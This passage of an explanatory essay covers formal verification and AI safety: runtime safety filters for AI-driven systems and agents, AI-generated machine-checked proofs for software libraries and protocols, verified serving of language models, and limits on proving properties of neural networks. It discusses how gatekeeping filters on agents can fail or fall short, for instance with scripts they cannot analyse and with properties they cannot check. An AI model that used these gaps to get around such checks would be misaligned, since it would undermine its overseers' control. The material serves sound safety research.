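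Suppose the car is 30 m away, moving at 20 m/s, and the network keeps commanding an acceleration of 2 m/s². The margin starts at 5 m. The filter allows the first command, which reduces the margin to 2.5 m. The second would reduce it to −0.05 m, so the filter lowers the acceleration to 1.8 m/s², which uses up the margin. From the third step onward, the filter brakes fully until the car stops. A more cautious version, which lets the margin shrink by at most 10% in each step, would brake at about 6 m/s² from the beginning. The proof is a few lines of algebra and holds for any network, even one that an attacker has retrained.

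F-16 fighters have carried a system with this structure since 2014, except that the pilot takes the place of the network. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain and, at the last moment to avoid a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Such a filter needs access to the relevant state. The fighter's system has the aircraft's position and a map, but no guarantee covers a mast that is missing from the map. If the car's filter gets the distance from a camera network instead of a radar, its proof again depends on a contract for that network.

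It also needs a fallback that is safe from every state it allows. A car can brake and a fighter jet can climb, but an agent that adjusts hospital ventilators cannot safely just stop, and the safe alternative may itself require medical judgement.

Finally, a program must be able to compute whether the property holds. "The owner can restore every record the agent deletes" passes this test if the filter can access the backups. Checking it is harder if the agent runs a downloaded script instead of a plain delete command, since the filter must then determine what the script does. Like the gate between agents, the filter then has to reject some harmless scripts. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents this limit as an impossibility theorem for the gatekeeping of AI agents. The property "the agent's e-mail does not mislead its reader" fails the test altogether.

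### What AI has proved about software

Filters, gates and the operating systems they run on are ordinary software, and proving such software correct now takes far less effort than it used to. Language models are well suited to writing the proofs because nobody has to trust them. Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again.

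AI systems now write proofs on a new scale. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude, working largely on its own, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, about 80 times as many as the seL4 proof, although line counts do not give a fair comparison of a model's work with a person's.

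In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem applied this ability to existing code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The team started with fuzzing harnesses, small programs that feed random bytes into a library to see whether it crashes. They turned each harness into a statement about all inputs, and Claude wrote a proof for the Rocq checker. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statement is that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

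There are more than 10^150,000,000 such inputs, so the proofs do not enumerate cases. They are still long, totalling about 180 million lines according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proof for one program of 18,000 machine instructions takes some 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. The work took a few weeks and uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including an overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In some cases Claude patched the code and then proved the patched version.

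These guarantees apply only to a single-threaded program for RISC-V processors with a fixed amount of memory, and only under a model of how Linux behaves. They don't cover errors from interactions between threads, libraries loaded at run time, or faulty hardware. *Pre-QED* (2026) shows that each proof also covers only the usage scenario in its harness, so it can hold while the library still has bugs. For example, a harness might open a file, read it and close it, while a real application keeps reading after an error. For 29 libraries, the paper offers new harnesses that model every legal use, and it presents proving them as an open challenge.

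A month later, Google DeepMind reported a much stronger kind of proof for Signal, a protocol for encrypted messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) connects security properties of the protocol, such as the secrecy of past messages after a key leaks, to the unmodified machine code of its reference implementation. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of Lean. All of it depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics, three times the length of the seL4 kernel, that the checker takes as given. An error in those lines would undermine the result.

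Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, conclude in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that specification and modelling become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. The flaws that remain in proved programs fit this conclusion. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program with a Lean proof. The tests found no memory errors in the application code, but they found two bugs, both in parts that the proof did not cover.

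### Verified software for running models

ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals offers £20 million, mostly for three to six teams that will use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. In each eight-week cycle, a team builds and proves software for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the last week is for reviewing the attacks and choosing a new target. ARIA includes the attackers because a specification may be incomplete and a proof may rest on assumptions that fail in use. ARIA estimates that only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks on code alone, without phishing, other deception or tampering with suppliers, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of the cost.

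In Keystone, one of the funded projects, Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL want to verify the software that runs language models. Donaldson finds this an appealing target because it has a clean specification, which is unusual for a large system. A transformer computes the next token as a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding tokens. Serving software uses many optimisations, such as processing several customers' requests together on one graphics processor and reusing stored results when two requests begin with the same text. The project aims to prove that the optimised program still computes the function. This would rule out serious faults, such as a mistake in the stored results that lets one customer's text influence another's answer.

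The specification has to state which rounding differences are acceptable, because batching requests can change the order of additions, and the order can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1.

A proof that inference code is correct does not show that the model's answers are safe. If the weights lead to instructions for making a weapon, a verified server will compute those instructions faithfully. The same proof would cover a harmless model and a dangerous one, because the weights are an input to the program and the specification places no condition on them. The proof can support other guarantees, because a theorem about a network concerns the mathematical function and applies to a deployed system only if the software computes that function.

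### Scale without soundness

Another way of using AI drops the proof checker and scales easily. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) starts from Hoare logic, a classic way to give each piece of a program a contract. For example, the contract {x > 0} y := x + 1 {y > 1} means that if x is positive beforehand, y is greater than 1 afterwards. Contracts normally have to be formulas, but in FM-Agent a language model writes them in English, and a language model also judges whether the code meets them.

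The tool derives each function's contract mainly from how the rest of the program uses that function. In one C compiler that Claude had written, a function recognised the language's reserved words, but first rejected any word that did not begin with one of 16 characters. This wrongly excluded "nullptr". When a model wrote the contract from the function's own code, it copied the mistake. Working from the calling code instead, it wrote a contract that required the function to recognise all reserved words, which revealed the bug.

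FM-Agent checked systems of up to 143,000 lines within two days each and found 522 new bugs, although the developers had already tested the code. But it is not sound. In a preliminary experiment by Ding and colleagues, the language model correctly predicted the result of small functions in 438 of 444 cases (98.6%). If each step of an argument were that reliable and errors were independent, a chain of 50 steps would be right only about half the time. Ding and colleagues guard against false alarms by running a test that triggers each suspected bug before they report it, but that test can't reveal bugs the model overlooks. Like fuzzing, FM-Agent is a very good way to find faults, but a clean report does not prove that there are none.

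### Whether AI provers can verify AI

Donaldson's account gives reasons to doubt that AI can soon prove things about language models, even if it can do so for 123 libraries in a few weeks. He separates the effort of writing a proof, which AI has reduced, from the limits of algorithms that search automatically. He is less hopeful about those limits: "a clever language model cannot make the state space of a system smaller". He expects AI to help in limited ways, such as repairing proofs that break after a small edit and making new verification algorithms easier to try out.

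The opposing view is that the exponential counts apply only to search, which a clever proof can avoid. For example, satisfiability solvers learn clauses by a form of reasoning called resolution, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes with one in each. A person can prove the same fact by counting. Finding such an argument is the kind of work that language models have become good at. Donaldson considers the objection that proof search is intractable too, and replies that writing a proof seems more like programming than like solving an NP-hard instance.

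Each position is right in some cases, depending on whether a short proof exists. Most specialists believe that NP differs from coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. If so, no proof system has short proofs for all true safety properties of ReLU networks, however capable the prover. This would not settle whether the networks people train are among the hard cases.

At 33 lines for each weight, the rate of the library proofs, a network with a billion weights would need 33 billion lines of proof. That is about 180 times what Claude wrote for the libraries, but it is not out of the question at the pace of 2026. The harder problem is what those lines would contain. A library function usually avoids overflowing its buffer for a reason, such as an earlier check on the length, and a prover can find that reason in the code even if nobody designed the library for proof.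 A network's good behaviour may have no comparable reason behind it and may instead result from many small influences that happen to balance.

Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal are among the researchers behind the library proofs, and they also led the study of compact proofs for small networks. Those compact proofs depended on a good explanation of how the networks worked, and AI provers could test many more explanations than people can. But even the best explanation of a language model may leave structureless errors in the weights unexplained, and a proof would still have to bound them.
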